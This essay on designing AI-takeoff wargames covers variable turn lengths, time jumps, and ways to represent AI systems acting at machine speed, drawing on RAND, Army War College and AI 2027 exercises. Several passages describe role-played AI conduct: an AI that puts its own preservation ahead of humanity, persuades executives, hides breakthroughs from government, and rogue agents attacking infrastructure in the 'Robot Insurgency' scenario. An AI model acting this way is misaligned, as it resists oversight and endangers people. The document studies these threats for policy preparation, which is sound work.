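A variable turn is one whose span of scenario time changes during the exercise. Wargamers used such turns before anyone ran exercises about AI. Wargame Developments, a group of wargame designers, calls them "variable-length bounds" in its handbook (2019). In its example of a battle, the two sides clearly won't meet for 12 hours, so the umpire moves the clock forward 12 hours at once instead of running 12 one-hour turns. The group warns that the idea is hard to grasp because different units reach their critical events at different times. It recommends keeping a standard turn and finding ways to fit several standard turns into one.

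Mason's *Wargaming Hybrid Warfare Part II* also describes variable time as a way to get through periods when little happens. In a takeoff exercise, however, the main reason to vary turn length is that AI research keeps getting faster. Turns of equal length would contain more and more research, so the designer shortens later turns to compensate.

### Equal AI progress in every turn

The simplest rule keeps AI progress per turn constant. If the progress multiplier is m, one month of scenario time contains as much AI research as humans alone would do in m months. A turn of T months then contains m × T months of human-only research. For every turn to contain the same amount, P months, m × T must equal P, so

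T = P / m

This rule is derived rather than taken from an existing exercise. The table applies it to the multipliers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast. P is 15 months, which makes the first turn three months long, and each turn takes 30 minutes to play.

| AI at the start of the turn | Multiplier | Scenario time per turn | Compression ratio | Turns to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
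| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3 months | 4,320 to 1 | 3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 18 days | 860 to 1 | 15 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 1.8 days | 86 to 1 | 76 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 5.4 hours | 11 to 1 | – |

The multiplier also rises within a turn, so the turns would be a little shorter than this. To get exact lengths, the facilitator would add up the multiplier day by day and end the turn when the total reached P. The number of turns would stay the same, because it depends only on how much research each step needs.

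The first problem is that getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about 94 turns, or 47 hours of play. Fitting the same 118 years of human-only research into six turns would put almost 20 years in each. The first turn would then cover about eight months, and the other five together would cover about two months. (This assumes that within each step, the multiplier rises by the same percentage for every year of research completed, which reproduces the forecast's medians for the last two steps.) After making one set of decisions in spring, players couldn't make another until the AI was close to being a superintelligent AI researcher.

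The turns shrink so much because the rule counts progress in years of human research, and 95 of the 118 years fall in the last step. A designer could instead count milestones and give each of the three steps two turns. With the forecast's medians, the turns would last about two months in the first two steps and one month in the last, so they would shrink much less. How much a designer should shorten the turns therefore depends on what counts as an equal amount of progress, and the designer can't get that from the forecast. A government might well have more to decide when AI first replaces its programmers than during the final decades' worth of research.

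The rule also depends on multipliers that are largely guesswork. If the true multiplier is half the forecast's, every turn should be twice as long. An exercise that began with the AI of November 2026 would need much longer turns at first, since the AI Futures Project put Anthropic's multiplier at 1.7. With P at 15 months, the opening turn would cover almost nine months.

### Turns too short for a government

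In an ordinary wargame, the length of a turn depends on the level of the conflict. According to *Time, Space, and the Hex*, a guide to wargame design, tactical games have turns of minutes to hours, operational games have turns of days or weeks, and strategic games have turns of months or seasons. Under the T = P / m rule, a takeoff exercise would pass through all three levels in one session, with the same people playing the same roles. The person playing the president, for example, would start by setting policy for a quarter and end by making decisions for the next few hours.

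Discussion becomes more realistic as turns shrink, because half an hour of talk has to represent five hours instead of three months. But each turn leaves less time for the players' decisions to take effect. Suppose the policy lag is 30 days, so inspectors arrive at a data centre a month after players order an inspection. At a multiplier of 5, they arrive within the same turn. At 25, they arrive during the next one. At 250, they arrive about 17 turns later, after more than eight hours of play, and at 2,000 they arrive about 133 turns later. Many governments would also need longer than a 5.4-hour turn just to assemble the right people.

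A designer therefore can't have both equal AI progress per turn and governments that act at a realistic speed. One compromise is a minimum turn length, such as a week. With P at 15 months, turns would shrink until the multiplier reached about 64 and then stay at one week. The last step to superintelligence would take about eight turns instead of 76, but each turn would contain nearly five years of human-only research at a multiplier of 250 and 38 years at 2,000. Human players could still act each week, but they would face a very different AI each time.

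Very short turns are playable when the players' own work moves quickly. Kwa (2026) ran an exercise at METR in which a manager and two researchers played themselves, with imaginary AI systems that had a time horizon of about 200 hours. Each turn covered half a working day and took 15 minutes. Five of those minutes were a team meeting, and the other ten represented five hours of work, a ratio of 30 to 1. The players recorded what they and their AI agents did hour by hour in a shared spreadsheet, and got through two simulated days in a two-hour session. The AI didn't improve during the game. The players also didn't have to pass laws or negotiate with China, so the exercise doesn't show that a cabinet could play at this time scale.

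### Counting decisions or setting a schedule

A designer can keep the number of human decisions per turn constant instead of the amount of AI progress. If each turn lasts until the government has faced three important decisions about AI, a turn covers three months when one comes up each month, and three days in a crisis when one comes up each day.

Under this rule, turns shrink only if the people in charge notice that something is happening. A company that hid a breakthrough would leave the government with long turns, and AI could advance a great deal before anyone outside the company acted. That may be realistic, but the facilitator has to judge what the government would have noticed without a formula to go by.

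Some wargames go further and don't give turns any defined length. In *Time Distortion in Wargames*, Russell describes a series of battle games that work this way, and acknowledges that some people think leaving the length undefined neglects a designer's duty. A takeoff exercise could hardly do without dates, because players need to know how much the AI has improved since they last acted.

Another option is to fix a schedule of changing turn lengths before play begins. In *Turn length*, lettowvorbeck (2011) asked about the First World War campaign in a computer wargame, and Hubert Cater replied that a turn covered 7 days in summer, 14 in spring and autumn, and 28 in winter. A summer therefore has about 13 turns and a winter about three. The schedule assumes that less happens in winter, which can be wrong. In *Time scale*, pzgndr (2002), a player of another wargame, asked what long winter turns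 would do to the Soviet winter counter-offensives of the Second World War.

A takeoff schedule can go wrong in the same way. If the US and China agree in October to slow down research, the multiplier might fall from 100 to 5. Under the T = P / m rule, turns would lengthen from under five days to three months. A schedule fixed in advance would keep shrinking them, and the players would spend the rest of the afternoon on a few weeks in which AI hardly changed.

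### The Army War College wargame

The US Army War College has run a wargame, Pacific Strategy, whose turns get much shorter as play goes on. Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield describe it in War Room, the college's online journal. Students plan campaigns for both sides after Taiwan declares independence and China invades. The first day simulates a six-month crisis in which each side tries to improve its position for war. The second day has two one-month turns, covering the invasion and the American response. The third day has two turns that together cover 72 hours of fighting.

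Spahr and colleagues don't say how many hours the students play. If they play eight hours a day, the compression ratio is about 540 to 1 on the first day, 180 to 1 on the second and 9 to 1 on the third. The last figure is somewhat too low because the closing discussion takes up part of the third day. If the discussion lasted two hours, the ratio would be 12 to 1.

Each turn begins with an intelligence report and orders from higher headquarters. The teams have one hour to plan their reconnaissance, and the faculty then reveal some of the enemy's units. At the end of the turn, each team gives a 30-minute briefing and hands in a map and a written plan, usually 5 to 10 pages long. The faculty decide the results with the help of a language model, announce the main ones immediately and deliver a detailed report 30 to 60 minutes later.

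A turn of 36 hours thus involves the same steps as a turn of a month. The shorter turn may suit the students' roles well, since a military staff might spend a few hours planning the next day and a half. The students also don't have to wait for politicians, because the faculty supply the orders from above. In a takeoff exercise, though, politicians are among the players, and their slowness is often part of what the designer wants to study.

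A takeoff also differs from a war in that AI progress itself speeds up. In Pacific Strategy, an aircraft carrier moves no faster on the third day than on the first, so shorter turns let the students examine the fighting in more detail. If the first day of the wargame was a single turn, turn length fell by a factor of 120, from six months to 36 hours. The multipliers in the takeoff forecast rise by a factor of 400, so if a takeoff exercise shortened its turns by the same factor as the wargame, its last turn would still contain over three times as much AI research as its first.

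Spahr and colleagues call the results "universally positive", but the pilot mainly tested simpler rules and the use of language models as assistants to the faculty. It had no comparison group with fixed-length turns, so its success can't be credited to the shrinking turns.

### Whether AI exercises shorten their turns

No published source states whether turns in the AI 2027 exercise get shorter as AI speeds up. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* gives the same span for every round. Turns in the Montréal version range from one to three months, so they could shrink, but no published rule sets when they should.

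Other people have looked for the rules too. In a comment on *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a volunteer for the project asked for a description of the exercise and complained of "precious little mechanical information". Another reader asked for the rules in the comments on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*.

*AGI animals wargame*, by Sentient Futures, describes an exercise adapted from the AI 2027 one. In Warsaw in September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement tested their strategies against rapid AI progress, playing four rounds in three hours. The scenario started in January 2029, and after the second round the facilitators announced that American companies had developed AGI. One participant concluded that the movement's usual strategies "didn't have time to play out". This write-up also doesn't say how much time a round covered, so readers can't tell whether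 that was a result of fast AI or of short rounds.

Most designers who publish turn lengths keep them fixed. *AGI development role playing game* and the game by Contrary Research each have rounds of equal length.

Sentinel, a group that prepares for global catastrophes, describes its chat program grim in *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*. Language models generate the results of players' actions and tell the story. Each action moves the game clock forward, so the exercise needs no standard turn, but the paper doesn't explain how far the clock moves. In a takeoff exercise, a designer could let a phone call take minutes and an inspection take weeks, but would then have to decide whose action sets the date when an AI company and a legislature act at once.

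### A four-hour timetable

The timetable below compares fixed and shrinking turns in a four-hour session. Both versions have six 30-minute turns and use the dates in *AI 2027*, from the start of April 2027 to the end of December. The shrinking version follows a preset schedule designed for this comparison, with dates that are easy to remember.

| Time in the room | Fixed turns | Shrinking turns | Compression ratio, shrinking turns |
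|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00–1:20 | Introduction | Introduction | – |
| 1:20–1:50 | 1 April–15 May | 1 April–30 June | 4,400 to 1 |
| 1:50–2:20 | 16 May–30 June | 1 July–31 August | 3,000 to 1 |
| 2:20–2:50 | 1 July–15 August | 1 September–31 October | 2,900 to 1 |
| 2:50–3:00 | Break | Break | – |
| 3:00–3:30 | 16 August–30 September | 1–30 November | 1,400 to 1 |
| 3:30–4:00 | 1 October–15 November | 1–21 December | 1,000 to 1 |
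| 4:00–4:30 | 16 November–31 December | 22–31 December | 480 to 1 |
| 4:30–5:00 | Debrief | Debrief | – |

With fixed turns, the ratio is always about 2,200 to 1. If players give their orders at the start of each turn, they act three times before August, when the superhuman AI researcher arrives in the scenario. After the start of November, when AI goes from superintelligent researcher to full superintelligence, they act only once. With shrinking turns, they act twice before August and three times from November on.

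Which version is better depends on the purpose of the exercise. A treaty with inspections takes months to negotiate and set up, so an exercise about treaties needs decisions in spring and summer, when the fixed version has more of them. For an exercise about whether a company would shut down a dangerous system in time, the decisions in December matter more. Neither version makes AI progress equal across turns. In the forecast, the final step contains 95 of the 118 years of research, and even the shrinking version has only three turns for it.

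The timetable also has no spare time. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* said that an AI Futures Project wargame they had played in lasted more than six hours. If a session with shrinking turns runs late and the facilitator drops the last turn, the players lose only ten days of scenario time, but superintelligence may arrive during those days.

### Hidden signals, budgets and the facilitator's power

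Shortening a turn during play can give away secret research, just as splitting the last turn can. The person playing the president might then send inspectors, which a real president would have no reason to do.

Bastionland's *Tempo* (2026) suggests that the referee of a role-playing game tell players when the game shifts between fast and slow. A takeoff exercise can get most of the benefit of this openness by handing out the full schedule at the start. The schedule shows players roughly when the designer expects the takeoff, but those who have read *AI 2027* already know this. A facilitator who needs to change turn lengths during play could also shorten a few turns for other reasons, such as an election or a blockade of Taiwan, so that a short turn doesn't always mean a breakthrough.

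Shorter turns also disrupt every allowance that players receive per turn. When pzgndr asked about variable turns in 2002, the question included whether resources and production changed with turn length. Faculty at the Army War College repeatedly had to work out things like how far a carrier could travel in 72 hours. Spahr and colleagues recommend giving everyone agreed figures beforehand.

If a government gets two actions per turn, it can act 8 times a year with three-month turns but 73 times with ten-day turns. Wargame Developments describes a similar fault in battle games with turns of two and a half minutes, which often reach a result within 10 to 20 turns. That is less than an hour of simulated fighting, while a similar historical engagement would have lasted many hours.

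Defining allowances per month and converting them for each turn fixes this. Probabilities need a different conversion from budgets. If an action has a 60% chance of success in a three-month turn, its chance in a turn of t months is 1 − 0.4^(t/3), assuming that success is equally likely at any time. That gives 26% for a one-month turn and about 10% for a ten-day turn.

Under the T = P / m rule, an AI company's research per turn stays the same, so the designer only has to rescale what everyone else can do in a turn. A government with two actions in the first three-month turn would get one action every 200 turns at a multiplier of 2,000. Its players would have almost nothing to do, which is another reason to set a minimum turn length.

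Shrinking turns are harder to manage in exercises without budgets. The Endgame, an exercise for about 40 players described in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, has no explicit limit on how much a team can do in a turn, and the game master decides what to allow. If the turns in such a game shrank, the game master would have to judge each time how much less a team could do in a week than in a quarter.

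Variable turns also give the facilitator more power over the result. A facilitator who ends a turn a week early can let a company release its model before a treaty takes effect. Players have reason to worry about this even if the facilitator is fair. Wargame Developments observes that players quickly suspect bias when an umpire runs the game and they can't check the results.

Mason mentions letting the player with the initiative, instead of the facilitator, decide whether a turn continues or ends. In a takeoff, that player would probably be the leading AI company, which could keep a turn going until it finished its research, before the government had another chance to act. A written rule like T = P / m seems safer, but the facilitator still has to judge how far a cyberattack or a chip shortage lowers the multiplier. The facilitator could write down the new multiplier and the length of the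 next turn before reading the players' orders, and show both figures at the debrief.

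## Skipping calm periods

Even with shrinking turns, players make decisions for every part of the scenario, including months in which they have little to decide. A designer can skip those months with a time jump, which moves the scenario date forward without player decisions in between. For example, an umpire might advance the clock by 12 hours because two armies won't meet before then.

A jump is easy to confuse with a long turn, since in either case the facilitator may announce that two years have passed. In a two-year turn, players decide what to do with those years. The US team in Intelligence Rising, for example, chooses two policy actions for the period. In a two-year jump, the team would only hear what happened, without choosing any actions. *Competitive Strategy Insights from Wargames* (Jensen, Watts and colleagues, 2020) describes Atlantic Council games with one turn for 2025–2030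 and another for 2030–2035. Those turns are very long, but no years are skipped between them because the second begins where the first ends.

### Equal steps and next events

Programmers simulating a system such as a warehouse can advance the clock in equal steps, say a minute at a time, and update the warehouse at each step, or they can jump straight to the next event. If deliveries arrive at 9:04, 9:31 and 10:15, a program that starts at 9:00 makes 75 updates using one-minute steps, but only three if it jumps from event to event. Both methods end up with the same stock, because nothing in the warehouse changes between deliveries.

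Fixed turns each cover the same amount of simulated time, while time jumps move an exercise straight to its next event. Suppose a scenario has crises on 10 April, 12 April and 20 September, and each turn takes half an hour to play. With monthly turns, players need six turns, or three hours, to cover all three crises, and both April crises fall in the same turn. If the facilitator jumps from crisis to crisis, players need three turns, or an hour and a half, and can respond to the first April crisis before the second begins.

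In a takeoff, though, AI research continues between crises, so a period can be calm only in the sense that nothing forces the players to make a decision. If the scenario followed *AI 2027*, the jump from 12 April to 20 September would skip the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in August, and players would return to a far more capable AI than the one they had left. A designer can avoid this by counting each milestone as an event, even if it causes no crisis.

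A program also works out the next event from its rules, but in an exercise a person has to choose it. A facilitator who stops only for attacks and breakthroughs will skip a week in June when China might have accepted an inspection treaty, and nobody at the table would know they had missed it.

### How to make a jump fair

When an exercise skips five months, players can reasonably object that they would have used that time. The following procedure takes about 15 minutes and leaves them some control. It is a proposal, not a description of an existing exercise.

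1. The facilitator announces the date the jump should reach. Each team writes standing instructions, which are orders that stay in force during the jump. The president might write, "Continue monthly inspections. If the company turns inspectors away, stop its chip deliveries."
2. Each team names a stopping condition, an event that would end the jump early. The company might name the loss of its chip deliveries.
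3. The facilitator moves the world forward month by month, using default trends written down before the exercise. These cover whatever changes without new decisions, such as AI progress, the supply of chips and the fate of a bill already before Congress. The facilitator rolls dice for anything uncertain.
4. When the jump ends, the facilitator tells the players what changed, which instructions took effect and why the clock stopped.

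If the facilitator plans a jump from 1 May to 1 November and the company turns inspectors away on 10 August, the president's instruction takes effect and the chips stop arriving. The company's stopping condition then ends the jump, and play resumes in August. Without these rules, the players would not learn until November that inspections had failed almost three months earlier.

If players have wide freedom in writing standing instructions for a skipped period, the skip becomes a long turn again, because writing those instructions involves making decisions. The facilitator can prevent this by letting players continue, suspend or enforce existing policies but not begin new ones.

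Stopping conditions need limits too. If five teams name one condition each, and each event independently has a 5% chance of happening in any month, a six-month jump reaches its planned date only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). With two conditions per team, the jump reaches that date only 5% of the time. Teams should also name only events that their characters would hear about, or the president could use a stopping condition to detect a secret breakthrough. As with short turns, a few random stops would help hide the real ones.

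A six-month jump that takes 15 minutes compresses time by about 17,000 to 1 (180 × 24 × 4 = 17,280). It replaces six monthly turns of half an hour each, or three hours of play. A jump that replaces only one of these turns saves 15 minutes, which is hardly worth losing the decisions players would have made in that turn.

### RAND's Infinite Potential exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises consist of two meetings with a jump in time between them. RAND runs them on a platform called Infinite Potential, which is also the title of its reports on them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Each session lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 participants and requires no preparation from them. An expert briefs the participants on a crisis, and a facilitator leads a discussion of how to respond. By the second meeting, the crisis has developed, usually for the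 worse, and they discuss it again. At the end, they review their first responses. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 players per session.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

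Participants often wanted to invest in American AI and relax energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give companies access to proprietary or even classified data. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought was left. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

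The summary by Predd and colleagues doesn't give a date for the second turn. China's 12-month deadline suggests a jump of less than a year, since the company's claim matters most while the Chinese programme is still running, but this is an inference. The length of the jump affects what the first-turn recommendations could have achieved. Looser energy rules would hardly have produced any more electricity in one month, but in 11 months a company might have connected a new data centre. Players need to know how much time has passed to judge whether their first decisions failed or just haven't had time to work.

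Robot Insurgency, a scenario that Smith and colleagues ran four times, skips about a week between its first and second turns. The first turn follows a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide. If the two meetings represent two hours of real discussion, the session covers 170 hours in two, an average time compression of 85 to 1, but the whole week passes during the second briefing.

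Even a one-week jump can matter. Participants said that an attack by China would call for a forceful response to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait, while a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China, and they thought it would be very difficult to do both. A group that mobilised against China in the first turn should therefore find cooperation harder in the second, after warships have spent a week heading for Taiwan. But RAND writes the second turn in advance, so every group comes back to essentially the same crisis. If the jump used standing instructions, the mobilisation would continue, and the facilitator would have to decide how China reacted. Participants also listed measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised, and these would make good standing instructions.

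Each exercise also skips time at the start. RAND sets the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and tells participants to assume that technology, geopolitics and known vulnerabilities have hardly changed, except where the scenario specifies otherwise. Participants in Robot Insurgency concluded that the US lacked the capabilities and plans it needed. They may well be right, but the exercise could not have shown them a prepared government, because its instructions ruled out a year of serious preparation.

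### The work done in calm periods

Governments build trust, negotiate treaties and train inspectors mostly between crises. Safety research also needs quiet months. An exercise that skips from one crisis to the next leaves this work out, and players may conclude that improvising is the only option. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw trust built over years do better than last-minute deals, so an exercise made up only of crises will show players only the kind of deal that usually fails.

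The objection is strongest for scenarios that are mainly about a long calm. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a future in which the US and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Playing those ten years in half-hour turns that each cover three months would take 20 hours. Playing them as five two-year jumps of 15 minutes, each followed by a half-hour turn, would take less than four hours, but the agreement would then last a decade with the players doing almost nothing to maintain it.

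Smith and colleagues defend the focus on crises by arguing that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the US to deal with mainly in advance, so policy will more likely evolve in response to specific incidents. An exercise made up of incidents can't test this argument because its design already assumes it. Intelligence Rising offers the argument a little support, because its teams played through the calm years and most failed to act early.

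RAND's participants also saw value in preparation. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises about a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Their 119 participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about economic and social disruption. Players in nearly all of them warned that AGI could put people out of work fast enough to overwhelm existing safety nets. But players who only recommend an early-warning system never have to build it or keep funding it through a year in which nobody falls ill, so their recommendations are weak evidence of whether a government would.

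A designer can restore some of the preparation lost in skipped periods by offering players choices before each jump. A government might pick two from a list of five, such as training inspectors, setting up a hotline to Beijing, funding safety research, building backup communications and stockpiling chips. Without a limit, players would take everything. The designer should write down beforehand how each choice changes the next crisis. With backup communications, for example, the president could still reach the armed forces during a cyberattack. These effects are the designer's guesses, so a game in which hotlines prevent wars is no evidence that real ones do. But the choices would show which preparations players drop when they can't choose them all.

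Trust is harder to restore after a jump. A facilitator can announce that relations between the US and China improved during the jump, but the people playing the two presidents have no memory of each other keeping a promise. Jumps therefore work better for periods of building and waiting, such as the construction of a chip factory, than for periods of diplomacy. If an exercise is about cooperation, players need at least one ordinary turn in the calm period so that they can make a promise and later find out whether the other side kept it.

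### Going back to the day before

A designer can also play the crisis first and the calm period afterwards, as RAND did when it developed the "Day After" method. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, ran four series of exercises on the spread of nuclear weapons, with more than 200 participants. Teams of 6 to 12 wrote a memo advising an imaginary president at each of three steps. They began on "the day of" a critical change in who held nuclear weapons or threatened to use them, and moved on to "the day after", when someone had used a nuclear weapon. Then they went back months or years to "the day before" and chose policies that might prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

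Although the exercises centred on nuclear use, many participants concluded that the US should focus on preventing such crises from becoming possible. So an exercise can centre on a crisis without teaching players to rely on improvisation. Every team ended by going back to the day before, so it is unclear how much that step contributed to the participants' conclusion.

Millot and colleagues considered a two-sided game, in which one group would play the US and another a new nuclear power. They rejected it partly because the games might have diverged so much that they would be hard to compare. The scripted jumps in RAND's AGI exercises involve the same trade-off, because six groups can discuss the same second turn only if it doesn't depend on what they did in the first.

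RAND used the method again in 1995 for an imagined conflict with Iran that included attacks on American computer networks. Molander, Riddile and Wilson report in *Strategic Information Warfare* (1996) that participants in the six runs liked the idea of a minimum set of information systems that would keep the country functioning through an attack. Building it would be another task for calm times, but participants weren't sure how anyone could do it.

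In the AGI exercises, going back is optional, and only some groups do it. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups used it to discuss building shutdown switches into robots and other networked products. They raised concerns about security, civil rights, and whether the government could work with so many manufacturers. Players who only wish for a shutdown switch during a crisis are less likely to encounter these problems.

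The method's weakness is hindsight, because players who have just been through a cyberattack will prepare for a cyberattack, while a real government doesn't know which crisis is coming. A designer with an hour to spare could send the group back a year, let it choose its preparations, and then present a different crisis, such as an engineered virus. The shutdown switches would be of little use against a virus, but a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model might help in both cases.

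## Representing AI systems that act at machine speed

Shrinking turns and time jumps affect every player equally, so they can't show that some characters get far more done in a month than others. The players acting as the president and an advanced AI each get half an hour for a one-month turn, even though the AI might do years of thinking in that month.

### Thinking speed, copies and better plans

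People who call an AI faster than a human may mean that it thinks more quickly, doing in an hour the reasoning that would take a person a day. They may instead mean that many copies of it work at once, or that it makes better plans and succeeds on the first attempt where a person would need ten.

A designer can represent an AI's thinking speed and number of copies by changing who acts when, and how often. These changes don't represent the quality of its plans, so an exercise can get an AI's timing right and its strategy badly wrong. A weak chess player with a whole day for each move would probably still lose to a grandmaster with ten minutes, and so would a thousand weak players voting on each move. AI 2027 likewise warns that guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than the best humans is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

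Running an AI faster has different effects from running more copies of it. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person a day, and each step depends on the one before. An AI that thinks ten times as fast finishes in one day. Ten copies at human speed still need ten days, because only one can work at a time. Copies help most with work that divides easily, such as holding talks with ten governments at once, while a defender who has to answer each new move in a cyberattack needs speed.

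### Half a million years in one turn

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company is running 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder in March 2027, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. By September it has 300,000 copies of a better system, at about 50 times human speed. The table shows what this amounts to in a one-month turn. The thinking times are calculated from the scenario's figures, and the last row uses its estimates of how much the AI speeds up research on algorithms.

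| | March 2027 | September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Thinking speed compared with a human | 30 times | 50 times |
| Thinking time per copy in one month | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| Thinking time of all copies in one month | 500,000 years | 1.25 million years |
| Progress on algorithms in one month | 4 months' worth | 50 months' worth |

The scenario treats the 200,000 copies as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 125,000 years of expert work in a month.

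If a one-month turn takes 30 minutes to play, time is compressed 1,440 to 1 for the person playing the president. A single copy of the AI does 2.5 years of thinking in that month, so the ratio for the person playing it is 43,200 to 1. For all the copies together, the ratio is more than 8 billion to 1, a gap too large for any rule to make up for.

The last row of the table suggests that a designer needs to represent only what the AI achieves, which is far less than its working hours imply. In March, half a million years of thinking yield only four months of progress on algorithms, because research has other bottlenecks. By June, algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI, but overall AI progress is only about five times as fast, because the company's computing power grows at its normal rate.

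The pace of the scenario already reflects what the AI achieves in AI research. A designer who follows *AI 2027* and also gives the AI player 30 times as many research actions counts the same speedup twice. The designer still needs a rule for how fast the AI does everything else, such as negotiating, advising a government or defending a network. The scenario has no multipliers for these tasks, so the designer has to guess.

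### A human in the AI's seat

When Adler played the AI, the dice gave it values that weren't evil but put its own preservation ahead of doing right by humanity. A human player could act on those values but couldn't match the AI's intelligence. "I'm not actually a superintelligence," Adler writes, and a real one could probably have improved on every plan Adler made.

This seems to bias the exercise in humanity's favour, but the facilitator can easily bias it towards the AI instead. A player who can't think of an argument that would win over a chief executive may simply announce that the AI persuades the executive. The facilitator then has to decide whether a superintelligence would succeed, and that ruling depends on what the facilitator already believes about superintelligence. If the AI loses the exercise, the result is only weakly reassuring, since a better planner might have won. If it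 wins, the debrief should establish how, because a win through moves that a competent human could have planned and carried out is more informative than one that rests on a generous ruling.

A designer can at least help the AI player think faster and more broadly. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* (2019) describes a US Army War College conference that year, where two dozen officers and civilian experts looked for cheap ways to imitate a military AI in a wargame. They suggested timing moves with a chess clock and giving the AI's side more time, or adding players to its team so it could consider more options at once. For a computer game, they suggested posting the board online and letting hundreds of strangers propose the AI's next move. Nobody had yet tried these ideas in the planned game.

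To represent the AI's speed, it makes more sense to send the AI player the opening briefing the day before than to shorten the president's half-hour turn. Matching the AI's 30-fold speed in March 2027 with a chess clock would give the president one minute for every half-hour the AI player gets, although a real president would have the whole month. Five hours of preparation is ten times as long as a half-hour turn, though much of it would be wasted once the other players did something unexpected.

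Using several players for one AI makes sense when the AI runs as many copies. Four people could share the role and talk to Washington, Beijing, the company and the press at the same time, which a single player can't do. They would have to agree on the AI's goals beforehand, and they would probably still coordinate worse than copies that share the same training and instructions.

### Broader orders and extra actions

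The easiest option is to leave the turn as it is and let the AI player give broader orders. A human minister might order a security review of one data centre, while the AI orders a review of every data centre in the country. This suits a system with thousands of copies and doesn't lengthen the session.

Broad orders leave out the AI's ability to react within a turn. If the review finds an intruder on the second day of the month, a fast AI would change its plans that afternoon, but its player has to wait for the next turn. The facilitator also has to decide how much one order can cover. "Review every data centre" seems reasonable and "make the country safe from cyberattack" doesn't, but there is no obvious line between them, and an ambitious player will keep trying broader orders.

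Giving the AI extra actions each turn sets an explicit limit on how much it can do. If each government gets two actions per turn, as in Intelligence Rising, the AI might get six. Players can see the size of its advantage, and a designer can change the number between sessions to find out how much that advantage matters.

The number of actions can't increase in proportion to the AI's thinking speed, however. Thirty times two is 60 actions, and a facilitator who spent one minute on each would need an hour to resolve one player's turn. A language model could resolve them faster, as in the game by Contrary Research, but the player would still have to think of 60 useful actions in half an hour.

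Giving a player extra actions is also more like simulating several copies of an AI than one faster AI. The player writes all six orders before seeing any results, so the sixth can't build on the outcome of the first. Simulating an AI that tries one approach, learns from the failure and tries another requires a different rule.

### Sub-turns for AI players

A sub-turn is a smaller step inside a turn in which only some players act. In a one-month turn with four sub-turns, the AI player could give new orders each week after seeing the results of the previous ones, while the president acts only once a month. Sub-turns come closest of all the options to showing quick thought, because each decision can depend on the outcome of the last.

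Military designers had already met the same problem. The US Naval War College asked CNA, a research organisation that works for the navy, how one game could include presidents, theatre commanders and the captains of individual ships. In *Wargaming Strategic Linkage*, Perla and Markowitz (2009) picture the decisions at each level as a wave. A pilot makes decisions at short intervals using little information, while a president makes them at long intervals using a great deal. These intervals also keep changing, so no single turn length suits everyone. If each day of a 90-day war takes an hour to play, the war takes 90 hours. Perla and Markowitz found no technical solution as long as people play at every level, and they thought that adding staff could make the problem worse.

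Perla and Markowitz describe several ways to combine time steps of different lengths. In the board game Jutland, players move fleets around the North Sea in steps of several hours until two fleets meet. They then fight the battle in steps of a few minutes, and return to the large map when the next long step is due. In what Perla and Markowitz call a stop-action game, the senior players wait while the junior ones finish a battle. Some computerised games give each level its own clock, and a program keeps the events in order. If an aircraft needs 50 minutes to reach its target, its pilot plays ten five-minute steps, and the program makes sure that the theatre commander, who plays in one-hour steps, sees the damage at the right moment. A facilitator with a notebook could keep an AI player's sub-turns in order in the same way.

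The analogy is imperfect because a ship's captain, on the fast clock, carries out the plan of an admiral on the slow one, while an advanced AI in a takeoff exercise may have goals of its own. The AI could change the situation the president faces before the president's next turn.

The main drawback of sub-turns is that the human players have to wait. Four five-minute sub-turns in each of six turns add up to two hours, or half of a four-hour session. To avoid the wait, a second facilitator could run the sub-turns in another room while the human players continue their discussion. This would be better than letting idle players watch the others, as one of the experts whom Perla and Markowitz interviewed suggested, recalling naval commanders who had learned from watching their subordinates fight. Watching would give players information that their characters wouldn't have. For example, a president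 who watched the AI's sub-turns would find out everything it was hiding.

The number of sub-turns is as arbitrary as the number of extra actions, and it is easy to let the AI player do too much in each one. A simple test is whether an action depends on someone slower than the AI. An AI that writes to a minister has to wait for the reply, however quickly it thinks, so the reply should arrive in a later sub-turn or at the end of the turn.

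### Letting the AI order last

If a designer wants to show quick reactions without adding any steps, the AI player can write orders last, after seeing what the others have done. The player should see only what the AI could have observed, such as public speeches, troop movements and messages on networks it can read. If the player also sees the president's secret orders, the AI gains information that speed alone would not give it.

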